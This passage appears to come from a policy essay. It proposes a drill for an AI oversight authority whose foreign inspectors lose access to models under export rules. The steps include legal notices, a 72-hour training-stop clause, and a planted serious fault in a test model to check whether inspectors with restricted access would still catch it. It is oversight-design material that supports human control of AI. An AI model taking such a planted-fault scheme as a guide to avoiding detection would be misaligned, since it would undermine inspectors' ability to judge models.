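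In the first hour of the drill, someone hands the lab's lawyer a mock letter, and the lawyer sends the text to the authority. The contract should require this, since Commerce doesn't publish such letters. Any foreign inspector whom the exemption doesn't protect logs out, because she may be personally liable for what she opens next. A colleague who still has access takes over the tests she was running and writes down what the model was doing.

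On the first day, the authority tells all its members who has lost access and to which models. The lab seals its training records and begins the license applications. If the agreement has a clause on stopping training, the 72 hours have already started, and the members check that they could make the lab stop.

In June, the first institutions got Mythos 5 back after 14 days, and none of them was foreign. The drill should therefore assume that no license arrives in the first two weeks. At the end, the members vote on whether to deploy a test model, using only what they could lawfully know. A second group with full access votes on the same model. The authority should plant a serious fault in at least one test model. If the first group approves that model and the second does not, the authority should not approve real models while its inspectors are shut out.
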